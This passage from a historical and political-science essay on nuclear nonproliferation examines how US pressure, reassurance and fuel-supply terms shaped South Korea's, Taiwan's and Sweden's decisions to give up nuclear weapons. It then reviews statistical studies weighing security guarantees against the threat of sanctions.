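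Park ended the negotiations with France that month. American officials had approached his ministers first, partly so that he could retreat without embarrassment. Sneider wrote in a cable of 5 January, the U.S. Embassy in Seoul's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976), that he could stop the programme without a humiliating loss of prestige for Park. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Choi and Lee accept that the American role was essential but think Washington would have found the job much harder without Canada. Although the United States dominated South Korea's defence, it did not dominate the market for nuclear technology, so it needed the other suppliers' help to keep South Korea from simply changing vendors.

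### Carter's withdrawal plan and the 1981 settlement

Park suspended the rest of Project 890, including the missile work, in December 1976. On 26 January 1977 President Carter ordered American nuclear weapons and the 2nd Infantry Division withdrawn from South Korea. That September Park's government restarted the missile programme. South Korea's interest in an independent deterrent rose when the American commitment wavered, as the security-guarantee explanation predicts.

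But the relapse was limited. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence that South Korea was designing a weapon, enriching uranium, stockpiling bomb fuel or trying again to buy a reprocessing plant. It did find nuclear researchers who thought they could comply with American wishes and still keep the option open by working on high explosives and missiles. The missiles mattered because South Korean planners had envisaged delivering nuclear weapons by missile from the start. They had first hoped to convert the Nike Hercules, an American air-defence missile, into a surface-to-surface weapon with a range of 350 kilometres, but American objections forced them to accept a limit of 180. South Korea resumed missile work in 1977 but still had no source of plutonium.

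Park and Carter's own senior advisers resisted Carter's plan to withdraw US troops, according to History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted*. When the two presidents met in Seoul on 30 June 1979, Carter would not promise to freeze troop levels, according to the transcript quoted in The Korea Times' *Declassified dossier sheds light on Seoul-Washington rift over USFK in 1979* (2021). But within weeks he suspended further withdrawals. That October, the head of South Korea's intelligence service shot and killed Park.

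General Chun Doo-hwan, who then seized power, visited President Reagan in Washington in February 1981. Reagan told him that the United States had no plans to withdraw its ground combat troops from Korea, and Chun's government wound down the remaining weapons-related research. Historians commonly describe this as a trade of nuclear ambitions for protection and recognition. The evidence for an explicit bargain is much thinner than the evidence for the pressure of 1975, and Chun had his own reasons to please Washington, since he had taken power by force and wanted the United States to treat him as legitimate.

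### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan's leaders feared an attack from the Communist mainland, which tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. From 1971 they also worried that Nixon's opening to Beijing would cost them American protection. Burr (1999), in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, reports that a Taiwanese source told American diplomats that President Chiang Kai-shek was behind the weapons effort. In the late 1960s one of Chiang's advisers, the physicist Ta-You Wu, apparently talked him out of the military's plan to buy a West German reactor. Wu argued that the weapons programme was too expensive and would lead to a confrontation with the United States, which suggests that American power could restrain Taiwan even before Washington made a threat.

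Taiwan's military kept trying. In 1969 the Nixon administration vetoed the sale of an American reprocessing plant, but that year Canada sold a research reactor to Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the military controlled. A reactor of the same type later made the plutonium for India's test. In November 1972 the CIA estimated that Taiwan's reactor could yield enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The agency thought Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a device, but doubted it would go on to do so, because a bomb might provoke Beijing and alienate Washington.

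A West German diplomat told the State Department that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with a German firm. In January 1973 the American ambassador in Taipei objected formally, and he later warned that the small plant could endanger Taiwan's nuclear power industry and its wider economy. The United States also raised its objections with the West German Foreign Office, which already agreed and pressed the firm to back out. After the firm did so, Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, said on 8 February that his government had decided not to buy the plant. Burr does not claim to know which pressure persuaded it. In October American officials learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies. They sent a study team in November, and Shen assured it that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea.

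According to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007), American embassies in Europe reported new talks in 1976 about a reprocessing plant. During inspections in Taiwan, Rudolf Rometsch, head of the IAEA's safeguards division, made discoveries that raised concern about secret reprocessing work at INER, and the *Washington Post* soon reported it. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island. Taiwan replied in writing that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave Unger his personal assurance, and his cabinet issued a public declaration.

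Within months American officials learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. American experts visited in January 1977 and concluded that much of the institute's work was more relevant to nuclear explosives than to power. Soon afterwards a source who was probably an IAEA inspector said that safeguards did not cover an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond, and that someone could have removed spent fuel through it unseen. Inspectors had not found any missing material.

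In March the State Department told Unger to demand that Taiwan place all its present and future nuclear facilities under the safeguards of its agreement with the United States. Unger was also to demand that Taiwan end fuel-cycle work that led to weapons-usable material, suspend its research reactor, send all its plutonium to the United States, and avoid any activity that Washington, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive. Chiang gave way in April. INER closed its "hot laboratory", where technicians could have separated small amounts of plutonium, and Taiwan ended the Dutch deal. INER told most of its staff that the reactor had stopped for routine maintenance.

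In 1978 American inspectors turned to the Chungshan Institute, a military research centre that they suspected of secret work on uranium enrichment. Its director did not want them there. Congress had just passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which let the president suspend nuclear exports to a country that violated safeguards or its agreement with the United States. In September Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, who had become president that May. Chiang told Ambassador Unger, who had never seen him so annoyed, that Taiwan's vulnerability and its "unique relationship" with the United States let Washington treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Even so, within a week he promised that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons. State Department intelligence officials then concluded that they had no evidence of a weapons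 programme, although some of INER's research needed close watching.

In January 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing, and its defence treaty with Taiwan was due to expire a year later. Some Taiwanese officials wanted to keep their nuclear options open. One told a defence symposium, over considerable opposition, "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Yet the American team that visited in May found the staff of INER highly cooperative and saw nothing suspicious. Taiwan did not openly resume weapons work as the treaty's end approached, perhaps because it still depended on American reactor exports and substantial informal American support.

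### The hot cell of 1988

Chiang's promise did not last. The CIA had recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear establishment, apparently including Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director. In early January 1988 Chang and his family vanished while on holiday. American officials visited the institute soon afterwards and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material by remote control. Taiwan could have used it to separate plutonium but had not yet done so.

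The Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down the research reactor, and that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign another written renunciation of nuclear weapons research. Many of the American documents from 1988 remain secret, so the published record is thin. One senior Taiwanese military officer later said that the programme had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction around that time. If so, the programme was still well short of a bomb, but some of Taiwan's scientists had continued their work through a decade of assurances.

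| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of fear** | North Korea, and doubts about the United States after the troop withdrawal of 1971 | Communist China, and doubts about the United States after its opening to Beijing |
| **Lever used** | Loss of reactor credits and nuclear cooperation, then vaguer warnings about the whole relationship | Loss of nuclear cooperation and exports, backed by dependence on the United States for security |
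| **Who detected the activity** | American diplomats and intelligence officers, with French confirmation of the contract | IAEA inspectors, American inspection teams, European officials and a CIA source |
| **Relapse** | Missile work resumed in 1977, with no known return to plutonium | Suspect work in 1977 and 1978, and a hot cell by 1988 |
| **Final settlement** | In 1981 Reagan said that troops would stay, and Chun wound down weapons research | In 1988 Taiwan gave up the hot cell and the reactor, and its president signed a renunciation |

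### Threats, reassurance or a good price

Hayes and Moon credit reassurance more than threats for Park's retreat. In August 1975 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger met Park and agreed that their forces could cope with a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. American commanders also adopted a war plan that would carry the fighting quickly into the North. A year later North Korean soldiers killed two Americans who were trying to trim a tree that blocked a view inside the demilitarised zone. The United States sent warships to the North Korean coast and flew B-52 bombers on daily practice runs. Hayes and Moon think this show of force impressed Park and, together with American threats, brought Project 890 to an end that December.

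The dates fit the suspension of December 1976 better than the cancellation of the French plant. Park gave up the plant in January, seven months before the killings. Schlesinger's visit came before both of Lho's refusals, so any reassurance it gave Park did not persuade him to cancel. The pressure on him increased between October and January. Kissinger's envoys approached more senior officials, spoke plainly about the $249 million and hinted at worse consequences, while the Canadian deadline drew near. Park's weapons project was also going badly, and the CIA thought that this and the lack of an urgent need for a bomb made him more willing to suspend it.

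The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka doubts that alliance pressure is as effective as South Korea's example suggests. He regards South Korea as an easy target because it relied so heavily on the United States for security, finance and technology, and he points to its relapse. South Korea's dependence limits how widely the lesson applies, but if anything it helps explain why pressure worked there. The relapse is a better objection, though it applies more to Taiwan, which continued forbidden work after making explicit promises. In South Korea, pressure cut off the route to plutonium but did not end the wish for an independent deterrent.

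Looking only at programmes that had already started may also understate the effect of pressure. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argues from cross-country statistics that dependent states tend not to start programmes if they expect sanctions. Ta-You Wu's advice to Chiang Kai-shek is an example of that reasoning.

Choi and Lee argue instead that Park's government had signalled before January 1976 that it was willing to stop, and that it held out for compensation, working closely with officials at France's atomic energy commission to get as much as it could from Washington. The record gives this some support. Hahm admitted in October that cancellation "might be necessary" if Washington insisted, and Nam was still asking for assurances in January. State Department officials feared being drawn into an endless discussion of American help, which suggests that they saw the same tactic.

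A government can bargain and yield to coercion at the same time. South Korea could demand something in return for cancelling because the United States badly wanted it to cancel, but it could not demand very much because refusing would have lost it American credits, Canadian reactors and perhaps more. The formal American offer was civilian help, such as a possible plant for making reactor fuel. President Ford's assurance that American troops and nuclear weapons would stay in South Korea, which Choi and Lee report from earlier scholarship, probably mattered more to South Korea. If that assurance secured the cancellation, Washington had promised only to continue what it was already doing, and Carter's withdrawal order a year later looked like a broken promise.

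Taiwan bargained less. Chiang asked for little, accepted demands that he found humiliating, and even offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work alongside his own. He may have offered this because he meant his promises, or because he needed the Americans to believe them while others continued the weapons work.

### Dependence, detection and suppliers

The United States could put pressure on South Korea and Taiwan because they depended on it. In the 1960s President Johnson's advisers concluded that force was too risky a way to stop Communist China's bomb and that embargoes did not work, and in the 1970s Washington failed to dissuade India and Pakistan. But Park and the Chiangs wanted a bomb because they depended on a protector that might leave, so each time Washington threatened the alliance it risked confirming the fear behind their programmes. This may be why American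 officials preferred to make threats about reactors.

The earlier the United States detected a nuclear programme, the less its pressure had to achieve. The National Security Archive, in *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions*, credits a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, with discovering the South Korean programme. By early 1975 American officials knew of both the programme and the French contract, so they could ask South Korea to cancel an unbuilt plant, which was far easier than asking it to surrender plutonium. They detected Taiwan's work later, and had to do so repeatedly. IAEA inspectors found physical clues there that diplomats had missed, but the agency could not have ordered the reactor shut. The United States could, and its teams went well beyond what the agency's rules allowed. Neither country's promises meant much unless someone checked them.

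One seller's refusal mattered only if other suppliers also refused. Taiwan's 1973 plan collapsed when a German firm withdrew, and South Korea's options narrowed because Canada made its reactor sale conditional on good behaviour and France did not defend its contract. These governments were American allies, which made them easier to approach, but they did not always do what Washington wanted. In the London talks, France and West Germany held out for weaker controls on reprocessing than the United States sought, while France was negotiating to sell a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. France gave way over South Korea because it had little money at stake and the United States cared a great deal. If the French plant had been worth as much as the reactors, or if France had seen an advantage in a South Korean bomb, the $249 million might have had much less effect.

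## Why did Sweden give up the bomb without an alliance?

South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, so American officials could threaten to withdraw it. Sweden was neutral, belonged to no alliance and paid for its American weapons. It had its own uranium, an aircraft industry and the strongest armed forces in Scandinavia. For more than twenty years it did research that would have let it build nuclear weapons, but in August 1968 it signed the NPT as a state without them. Few of the states that gave up such work were better placed to continue regardless of American wishes.

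### A power programme that could yield weapons

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Swedish military leaders asked the country's new defence research agency (FOA) how Sweden might use the technology. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) describes the joint civil and military programme that followed. In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop nuclear power. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA studied weapons while the company was to build reactors and a reprocessing plant that could supply plutonium. This arrangement would let the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, order a bomb later without creating a separate industry for it.

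Swedish planners wanted to be self-sufficient because the United States strictly controlled exports of nuclear material. They chose heavy-water reactors, which could run on natural uranium from Swedish shale. AB Atomenergi built one at Ågesta, south of Stockholm, and another at Marviken, near Norrköping. In 1955 FOA, the defence research institute, concluded that Sweden could make a bomb if it had the plutonium. On that evidence, *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) dates the country's latent capability two years earlier than most scholars had.

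FOA's scientists planned for 100 tactical weapons for use against an invading force. In 1954 Torsten Magnusson, the head of FOA's physics department, told an American official that Sweden would need such weapons within a couple of hours of a Soviet attack. Once the invaders had spread out across the country, it would be too late to use them.

The programme never had everything it needed to build a bomb. By 1968 Sweden still had no reprocessing plant and no secure supply of heavy water, and the Marviken reactor never went into operation. Engineers planned for two Swedish fighters, the Lansen and the Draken, to carry the bombs, but had not finished the work. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that the programme could have produced weapons within a few years, while the armed forces estimated in 1966 that it would take seven. Sweden therefore gave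 up the option of building nuclear weapons, which is easier than giving up weapons already built.

### Erlander's postponements

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the bomb. That year the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, called for it in a public report, and the political parties had to take positions. The Conservatives supported it, and the Liberals leaned towards it without committing themselves. The governing Social Democrats were split. Their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the bomb's strongest opponent.

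Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first wanted Sweden to have nuclear weapons. He had studied physics and talked about nuclear research with Niels Bohr. But he had to hold his party together, and in February 1956 he asked its board to put off the decision. He argued that Sweden did not yet know enough to build the weapon, and that deciding to build it would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, supporters could continue the technical preparations and opponents could continue to campaign. Thorsson declared that her federation would publicly oppose the bomb, and she and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out of the meeting. The rest of the board agreed to wait until 1958.

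By 1958 scientists were confident that Sweden could build a bomb. The government set out two research programmes, one to design a weapon and the other to study protection against a nuclear attack. In July the Riksdag funded protection research and left open whether to build a bomb. Jonter concluded from FOA's declassified files that its scientists overstepped this limit at least twice, when they worked out how Sweden could produce weapons and at what cost. He thinks the government adopted the term "protection research" to escape criticism. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped him get access to the files, disagreed with that part of his analysis. The ambiguity suited Erlander because both wings of his party could accept it.

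Postponing the decision gave the bomb's opponents time to build support. Thorsson organised local meetings. In 1958, 21 writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign. Its organisers kept communists off the platform so that nobody could use them to discredit it. Unions, churches and temperance societies also came out against the bomb. Polls in 1957 found 40% of Swedes in favour, 36% against and 24% unsure. By 1965, 17% were in favour, 69% against and 14% unsure. The campaign probably wasn't the only cause, since Swedes also came to think a Soviet attack less likely.

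Erlander changed his mind as well. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable, but did not say so publicly. According to the National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?*, he had privately decided against the bomb by the mid-1960s and kept delaying decisions on funding it.

### Aircraft or bombs

The armed services also had doubts. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, at their expense. The air force was developing a costly new fighter and feared that the bomb would force it to cut back. American strategists under President Kennedy were also relying less on early and massive use of nuclear weapons, which led Swedish planners to reconsider what a small Swedish arsenal would achieve.

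Jonter thinks the military had backed away from the bomb by 1965, when the supreme commander called it a political matter and asked only for research funds. American intelligence from the time suggests that military leaders were more stubborn. In May 1965, Hughes reported in *Swedish Military Chief Seeks Appropriation for Nuclear Weapons in Next Budget* that the commander, Torsten Rapp, had asked to include the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons in the next budget. A year later, Rapp wanted a modest sum to shorten the time needed to build a bomb from seven years to three or four.

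Thomas Hughes, who ran the US State Department's intelligence bureau, thought the government accepted Rapp's case on security grounds but feared for its majority. Hughes explained in *Nuclear Weapons Question Continues to Plague Swedish Government* (1966) that a few defections by Social Democratic members of parliament could have brought the government down. He predicted that Sweden would probably authorise the planning sooner or later if no effective international controls emerged.

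In early 1967 the government froze defence spending, except for increases to match rising prices, so defence's share of national income would fall below 4% for the first time in over ten years. *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review* (Denney, 1967) attributes the freeze mainly to inflation and a trade deficit, and also to the Social Democrats' heavy losses in the 1966 local elections. The all-party defence commission took no action on Rapp's request, and its instructions to him on adjusting to the cuts specifically left out nuclear weapons.

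### American fuel on American terms

The United States first tried to limit Sweden's nuclear work by withholding exports. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear trade, froze exports to Sweden. It relaxed the freeze that summer but left Swedish applications pending. Swedish scientists turned to France, which lent them three tonnes of uranium for their first reactor, and to Norway, which supplied the heavy water.

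Jonter (1999), in *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (Sweden, the USA and nuclear energy), traces the change in American policy after President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953. Sweden could now buy American enriched uranium, equipment and know-how if it promised not to use them for weapons. A 1956 agreement barred Sweden from using American material even for weapons research. A 1958 agreement allowed it up to 200 kilograms of uranium-235 in enriched fuel and required it to reprocess American material only in plants that the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted. From 1960, American inspectors came once or twice a year. The state power utility, Vattenfall, complained about the inspections but accepted that Sweden could not develop nuclear power without them.

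The Americans also cut the price of enriched uranium at the end of the 1950s, which made light-water reactors much cheaper to run. Experts from Sweden's power industry calculated that imported uranium would cost 70% less than uranium mined at home, but the Riksdag still approved a large domestic uranium plant at Ranstad in 1960 for the sake of independence. By the mid-1960s, light-water reactors, which are a poorer source of bomb material, had replaced heavy-water reactors in Sweden's plans.

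American officials didn't have to threaten anyone to get this result. They offered a benefit with a condition attached, and Swedish engineers and accountants had their own reasons to accept it. The United States gained leverage later, because a country whose power stations relied on American fuel would have put its electricity at risk by making a bomb. This approach is slower than the pressure on Seoul in 1975 and works only if the supplier is cheaper than the alternatives, but the buyer has no humiliating demand to resist.

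Weapons sales had a similar effect. Between 1954 and 1960 Swedish officials asked several times about getting nuclear weapons from the United States. Malte Jacobsson, chairman of the government's atomic committee, asked whether Washington would sell "a small number, say 25". The Americans replied that their law allowed such nuclear cooperation only with partners in mutual defence, and Sweden would not compromise its neutrality to become one. It could buy conventional missiles, however, and had ordered 2,000 American Sidewinders by mid-1959. Later it received permission to manufacture American missile systems, and Jonter thinks this dependence on American weapons gave American leaders further leverage over the nuclear question.

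In April 1960 the US National Security Council decided to firmly oppose a Swedish bomb. It agreed to sell Sweden modern weapons but no nuclear warheads, and to "discourage Sweden from producing its own nuclear weapons". It reasoned that a bomb would use money Sweden could spend on modernising its conventional forces, which were useful to the West. It also saw a possible advantage in a Swedish bomb, which might make Denmark and Norway more willing to accept American warheads on their soil.

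### A promise that Stockholm never received

The same policy paper contains an apparent security guarantee. The National Security Council wanted the United States to be ready to help Sweden, through NATO or the United Nations, if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. But the Council removed an earlier version of this commitment in April 1960, and President Eisenhower approved the final wording only in November. The Council agreed that the commitment should guide only American planning, not NATO's. President Kennedy rescinded the whole paper in May 1962.

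Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this intention, so the paper itself cannot explain Swedish restraint. But Swedish officers seem to have sensed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. Jonter thinks this belief made it easier for the officers and the Conservatives to give up the bomb.

Swedish planners had their own reasons to expect Western help in a war. *Had there been a war* (1994), the report of a Swedish government inquiry, the Commission on Neutrality Policy, traces this expectation back well before 1960. Swedlund's 1954 report assumed that Western bombing of Soviet bases would help Sweden indirectly, whether or not it belonged to an alliance. A confidential 1956 memorandum, written for a committee that included opposition leaders, listed atomic strikes on a Soviet invasion fleet as a possible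 form of direct help, but described such help as unlikely early in a war. In 1968 another defence committee recommended against Swedish nuclear weapons and concluded that Sweden was in effect "under the nuclear umbrella in much the same way" as its neighbours. The committee reasoned that an attacker could never be sure that the other side's nuclear weapons would not be used.

Sweden's location gave it much of the protection of a treaty, because the United States could not easily let the Soviet Union take Sweden and still defend Norway. France's allies similarly had to shield France after it left NATO's military command. But expecting Western help was not enough to make Sweden give up the bomb, since Swedlund expected that help in the same report in which he asked for the bomb.

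### Which cause could Sweden have done without?

Jonter attributes Sweden's decision to give up the bomb to public opposition, American discouragement, and a conflict between cheap nuclear power and keeping the weapons option open. He also finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skill.

Maria Rost Rublee, a political scientist, puts more weight on norms. In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), which includes Sweden among its cases, she argues that growing international disapproval of the spread of nuclear weapons changed how leaders judged their value. Hughes's 1966 report partly supports her. He found Social Democratic leaders sensitive to pressure against proliferation, unlikely to build a bomb if comparable countries did not, and eager for a treaty as a way out of their dilemma. But the norm did not yet bind them. Sweden reserved the right to start a weapons programme when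 it signed the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, and in 1967 its defence minister still opposed a formal renunciation, partly because the option put pressure on the great powers to disarm. Sweden was also helping to create the norm, which to some extent grew out of Swedish domestic politics. Undén had proposed a test moratorium at the United Nations in 1957, and from 1962 the diplomat Alva Myrdal pressed for disarmament at the Geneva talks.

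Jonter's 1999 report makes the strongest case for American influence, arguing that American aid sped up Sweden's civil programme while limiting its freedom to make weapons. American analysts went further in 1960, arguing that a Swedish bomb would be slow and costly to build without Western designs and equipment.

If the United States had been willing to sell Sweden warheads without asking it to compromise its neutrality, Sweden might well have become a nuclear state, or at least a host to American weapons. In the late 1950s supporters of the bomb still slightly outnumbered opponents, and buying warheads would have spared Sweden most of the cost. If the United States had refused to sell warheads but never cut the price of enriched uranium, the heavy-water programme would probably have lasted longer and the seven-year wait would have been shorter. The Riksdag would still have had to vote for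 a bomb, though, and by 1965 the public opposed one by four to one.

If the Social Democrats had united behind the bomb in 1958, with everything else unchanged, it seems quite likely that Sweden would have had one by the early 1970s. The party would have had Conservative support, confident scientists and an evenly divided public. American opposition could have made the project slower and more expensive, but France tested its own bomb in 1960 without American approval.

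Removing the NPT would probably have changed less. Sweden might have kept its option formally open for longer, as Hughes expected, but Erlander had already decided against using it. The effect of removing the nuclear umbrella is harder to judge. If Swedish officers had thought the West would abandon them, Rapp would have had a stronger case and the public might have been more frightened.

Sweden therefore seems more likely to have built a bomb without the split in its governing party than without any other single cause of its restraint. The split forced Erlander to wait, and in the meantime falling fuel prices and easing fear weakened the case for a bomb. American policy mattered most in the 1950s, when it closed off the quick route to a bomb, and later it made the slow route easier to give up.

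Sweden's case refutes the claim that restraint always requires a threat or a promise from a dominant state. It does not show that restraint would have been as likely without such a state, because the United States set the price of reactor fuel and its forces backed Sweden's neighbours. Between 1957 and 1965 American fuel became cheaper, fear of the Soviet Union eased and support for the bomb collapsed, so this case alone cannot show how much each change mattered. Sweden was also atypical. It was an open democracy where the bomb's opponents could organise, and its government had time to wait. In South Korea, Park Chung Hee's opponents lacked that freedom, and he thought the United States, his protector, was already leaving.

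## Across all countries, did threats or protection matter more?

South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden are only three cases. To find out what usually influences governments' decisions about nuclear weapons, political scientists have compared all countries, including the great majority that never began a weapons programme. Many think American power helped keep the number of nuclear states small, but they disagree about whether the United States did this mainly by protecting its allies or by threatening them.

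### Protection as a substitute for a bomb

A state in danger wants nuclear weapons to deter its enemy, but it may not need its own if a nuclear-armed ally promises to deter that enemy. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this idea by comparing many countries statistically and by tracing what South Korea did between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek the bomb.

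Studies of this kind usually treat each country in each year as one observation. Researchers record how far the country had gone towards nuclear weapons (not at all, exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon or owning one) and whether a nuclear power had promised to defend it. They also record other conditions that make a weapons programme more likely, such as a large industrial base or a hostile neighbour. They then estimate whether protected countries advanced less often than similar unprotected countries.

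Gartzke and Kroenig (2013) introduce the journal issue containing the study in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. They write that Bleek and Lorber explained why earlier studies had reached conflicting results and improved the data on which states had guarantees. The link between protection and restraint then held for exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons.

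A statistically significant pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but significance does not measure the size of an effect or identify its cause. A dataset that marks a country as protected also marks it as vulnerable to threats, so either protection or threats could explain fewer programmes among protected states.

Simple counts make protection look weaker. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites political scientist Gene Gerzhoy's finding that 12 of 27 American client states (44%) explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts about thirty states that have at least considered the bomb since 1945, whether or not they seriously pursued it, and more than half of them were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, 5 of 14 NATO allies had considered the bomb, compared with 1 of the 7 members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

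The counts and the statistical result can both be right. America's allies included many of the world's richest industrial countries, and several of them faced Soviet, Chinese or North Korean armies. Even without an alliance, they would have had unusual means and motives to build a bomb, and Bleek and Lorber's method is meant to account for that. Timing also matters because Britain decided to build its bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed. But if a guarantee reliably removed the wish for a bomb, we would expect far fewer than 12 of the 27 clients to have looked into one.

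### West Germany's interest in the bomb

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, offers an explanation for those twelve. A client in a dangerous place can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it wants both the guarantee and a bomb as insurance. To stop the client from building one, the protector has to threaten to leave if the programme continues and promise to stay if it ends. Gerzhoy expects this to work if the client depends heavily on the protector's military support.

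His evidence is West Germany between 1954 and 1969, which had perhaps the strongest protection the United States has ever given an ally. It had a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of American soldiers on its territory, and American nuclear weapons that its own troops could physically access under a NATO plan. If reassurance alone were enough, it should have been enough for West Germany.

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German territory, but the promise did not rule out getting them another way. In 1957 and 1958 his defence minister discussed developing them jointly with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle came to power in France and ended the talks. Adenauer feared that the United States would reduce its forces in Europe and would hesitate to use nuclear weapons once Soviet missiles could reach American cities.

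In January 1963 Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with France, which by then had its own bomb and wanted Europe to rely less on Washington. The Kennedy administration warned that American troops might leave, and the West German parliament added a preamble to the treaty that reaffirmed the country's ties to NATO. Washington also offered reassurance, including a proposal for a Multilateral Force, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several NATO countries. When President Johnson dropped the proposal, West Germany again showed interest in nuclear weapons.

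West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969. Gerzhoy credits the combination of American threats and assurances. But Willy Brandt had become chancellor a month earlier, and he wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, which had long demanded that West Germany give up nuclear weapons. American pressure may explain why earlier governments made little progress toward a bomb, while Brandt's election helps explain why the country formally renounced it in 1969.

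Miller accepts most of Gerzhoy's account but asks how much assurance is enough. Gerzhoy emphasises troops and consultation on strategy, yet West Germany's reaction to the loss of the Multilateral Force suggests that it also wanted a share in controlling the weapons. Miller also asks why West Germany did not foresee the threats and stay away from the bomb in the first place, and answers that the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s.

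The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have a narrower theory of protection, in which a client is unlikely to want the bomb if its ally shares all of its serious threats and can deal with them. Miller objects that West Germany met both conditions. Its only serious threat was the Soviet Union, which was also America's main enemy, and the United States had committed enormous forces to stopping a Soviet attack. Debs and Monteiro agree with Gerzhoy that Washington coerced Bonn, but their theory does not explain why it needed to.

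They could reply that the United States became less able to protect West Germany once the Soviet Union could strike American cities. That would explain West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons, but by the same reasoning no ally facing a nuclear superpower would be fully protected. The theory would then differ much less from Gerzhoy's.

### The programmes that never started

Threats are harder to assess than guarantees because the most successful ones leave no evidence. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) looked for the effect of threats in a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He also compiled a dataset of US sanctions imposed over nuclear weapons work and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail.

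He found a change in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that tied American support to nuclear restraint and Washington began to use sanctions regularly. Since then, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, but the threat of sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting one.

Imposed sanctions have a poor record. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann pointed to the count of 22 cases in the book where Miller developed this argument. Sanctions stopped the nuclear programme in 3 of those cases, or about 14%. They failed against South Africa between 1975 and 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea from 2002.

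An example with invented numbers shows why this rate can mislead. Suppose ten states are tempted to build a bomb. Eight rely on the United States for trade, aid or defence, and two do not. Washington announces that it will punish any state that starts a programme. The eight believe it and never start. The other two start anyway, and they carry on after the United States sanctions them. The sanctions record would contain two cases and no successes, although the threat may have prevented eight programmes.

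How many programmes the threat prevented depends on what the eight would have done without it. If all eight would have started, the threat stopped eight programmes out of ten. If only three would have started, it stopped three out of five. If none would have, it achieved nothing. In all three cases, the visible record is no successes out of two. Fuhrmann compares this to judging speed limits by counting tickets, which leaves out drivers who slowed down because they expected a fine.

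Miller's solution is to compare dependent and insulated states before and after the threat became believable. Suppose that three in ten tempted states of each kind started a programme before the new laws, and that afterwards the rate fell to zero among dependent states but stayed the same among insulated ones. If states everywhere had simply lost interest in the bomb, both rates should have fallen. A fall among dependent states alone suggests that they held back because they had something to lose.

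Miller measured dependence by factors such as trade with the United States, American aid and the presence of American troops. He found that since the late 1970s, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and that the only states that pursued them were insulated and inward-looking.

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq began one afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of Miller's research. The rate fell from about one new programme every two years to about one every fifteen. Researchers often date the start of North Korea's programme to around 1980, and counting it in the later period would make the fall smaller but still steep. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller attributes most of the decline to the deterrent effect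 of sanctions.

The precise share is much less certain than the fall itself. Miller's sample covers most of the world for half a century but contains few programmes, so reclassifying two or three could noticeably change the estimate.

Miller's argument also explains the few successes against programmes already under way. Sanctions should work against a government that did not expect them or expected much milder ones. South Korea and Taiwan began their work before the laws of the 1970s, so they probably underestimated the risk. Iraq, and Iran for a time, faced broad international sanctions when they may have expected only American ones. The United States needed other countries to make its pressure on Iraq and Iran effective.

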